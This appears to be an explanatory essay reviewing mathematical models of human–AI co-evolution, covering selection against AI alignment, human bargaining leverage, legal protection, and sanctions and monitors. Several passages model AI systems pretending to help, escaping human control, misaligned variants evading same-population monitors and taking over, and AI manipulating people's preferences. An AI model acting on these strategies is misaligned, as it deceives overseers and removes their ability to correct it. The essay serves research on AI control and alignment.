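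Suppose p is 2% and c is 10%. A lineage that depends entirely on people for restoration will help them 20% of the time. If its own capacity is a tenth of theirs, it will help only about 10% of the time, and if its capacity is slightly more than a fifth of theirs, competition favours no help at all. Even a lineage's full dependence protects people only if they correctly restore the systems that help, rather than those that don't, in more than about 86% of their decisions.

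People may not keep checking how AI behaves, because checking takes effort and those who don't check can share the benefits. If everyone shares the benefits equally, competition in the model eliminates the people who check. If the AI population grows while the total amount of human support stays fixed, each AI's share can also become too small to matter.

Some alignment may survive, but not enough to prevent the human population from declining. If preventing a decline requires a third of AI actions to be helpful, 20% isn't enough. In the model, however, AI that depends entirely on people cannot drive them to extinction, because a shrinking human population can restore fewer AI systems.

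When AI can restore itself, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different sequences of failures, and in 52% alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the important quantities are hard to estimate and they assume AI's effects on human population growth instead of deriving them.

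*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents another mathematical model, with a more hopeful result. In this model, people and AI can settle into a stable relationship with little domination if governance is suitable. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination or keep both sides in a relationship that benefits them only weakly. This is compatible with Lo and Zhao's result, because a relationship can be stable under good governance even if competition gradually weakens the behaviour that sustains it.

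### Would people stay needed?

People might remain useful even if AI could do every task better. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts demand for human work from wealthy buyers who value it as a mark of status, and from institutions that need a person to be accountable. But it warns that workers' bargaining power may fall while productivity rises.

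Mohseni's model shows how this could happen. If an AI can buy the same service from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have leverage. In one of his examples, 5% of people control the AI's computing supply. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay better off than before until it can keep more than 92% of its productivity without human support. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI can keep only half of its productivity. This gap results from the example's assumption that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, but it shows how an average could hide widespread losses.

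An AI that no longer needed people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had before AI, so the end of mutual benefit need not be a disaster. People would still be in danger if the AI wanted the same land, energy or materials as they do.

### Law, care and sanctions

Legal institutions could protect people after they lose their economic leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers fears of gradual disempowerment partly by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Mohseni replies that laws need enforcers. People can enforce them only if they can still impose serious penalties on AI, and if AI does the enforcing, its own alignment matters.

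AI might instead remain a tool with no goals of its own. The people who control it would then take its place in the bargain, and everyone else would depend on how much those people cared about them. Korinek and Balwit identified this gap between direct and social alignment.

Building care into AI would address the problem more directly, but a system may learn to care about a measure of welfare instead of welfare itself. In Mohseni's model, an AI with an α of 0.9 behaves as if α were 0.82 when only half the weight in its measure is on people's actual welfare. An AI might also raise its score on the measure by changing what people want.

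Competition could eliminate even AIs that genuinely care about people unless misaligned variants face sanctions. Suppose aligned variants leave people 35% of the resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. If a misaligned variant loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch more than 70% of them to stop them spreading. If the monitors come from the same AI population, their detection rate falls as misalignment spreads. If that rate starts at 80%, misaligned variants take over once they exceed 12.5% of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside that population.

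His definition of sanctions includes customers leaving a misaligned system. But customers who prefer an agreeable chatbot to a candid one would punish the wrong behaviour.

Harsher penalties can also encourage deception. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15% and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Honest help is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. If the penalty is weaker, systems grow faster by openly directing themselves. If it is stronger, honest systems lose so much growth to mistaken penalties that pretending becomes the better strategy.

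Even successful control may have only a temporary effect. Suppose controls end, people stop favouring helpful systems, and helping reduces a system's growth by 5% in each AI generation. If failures are rare and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within that human generation.
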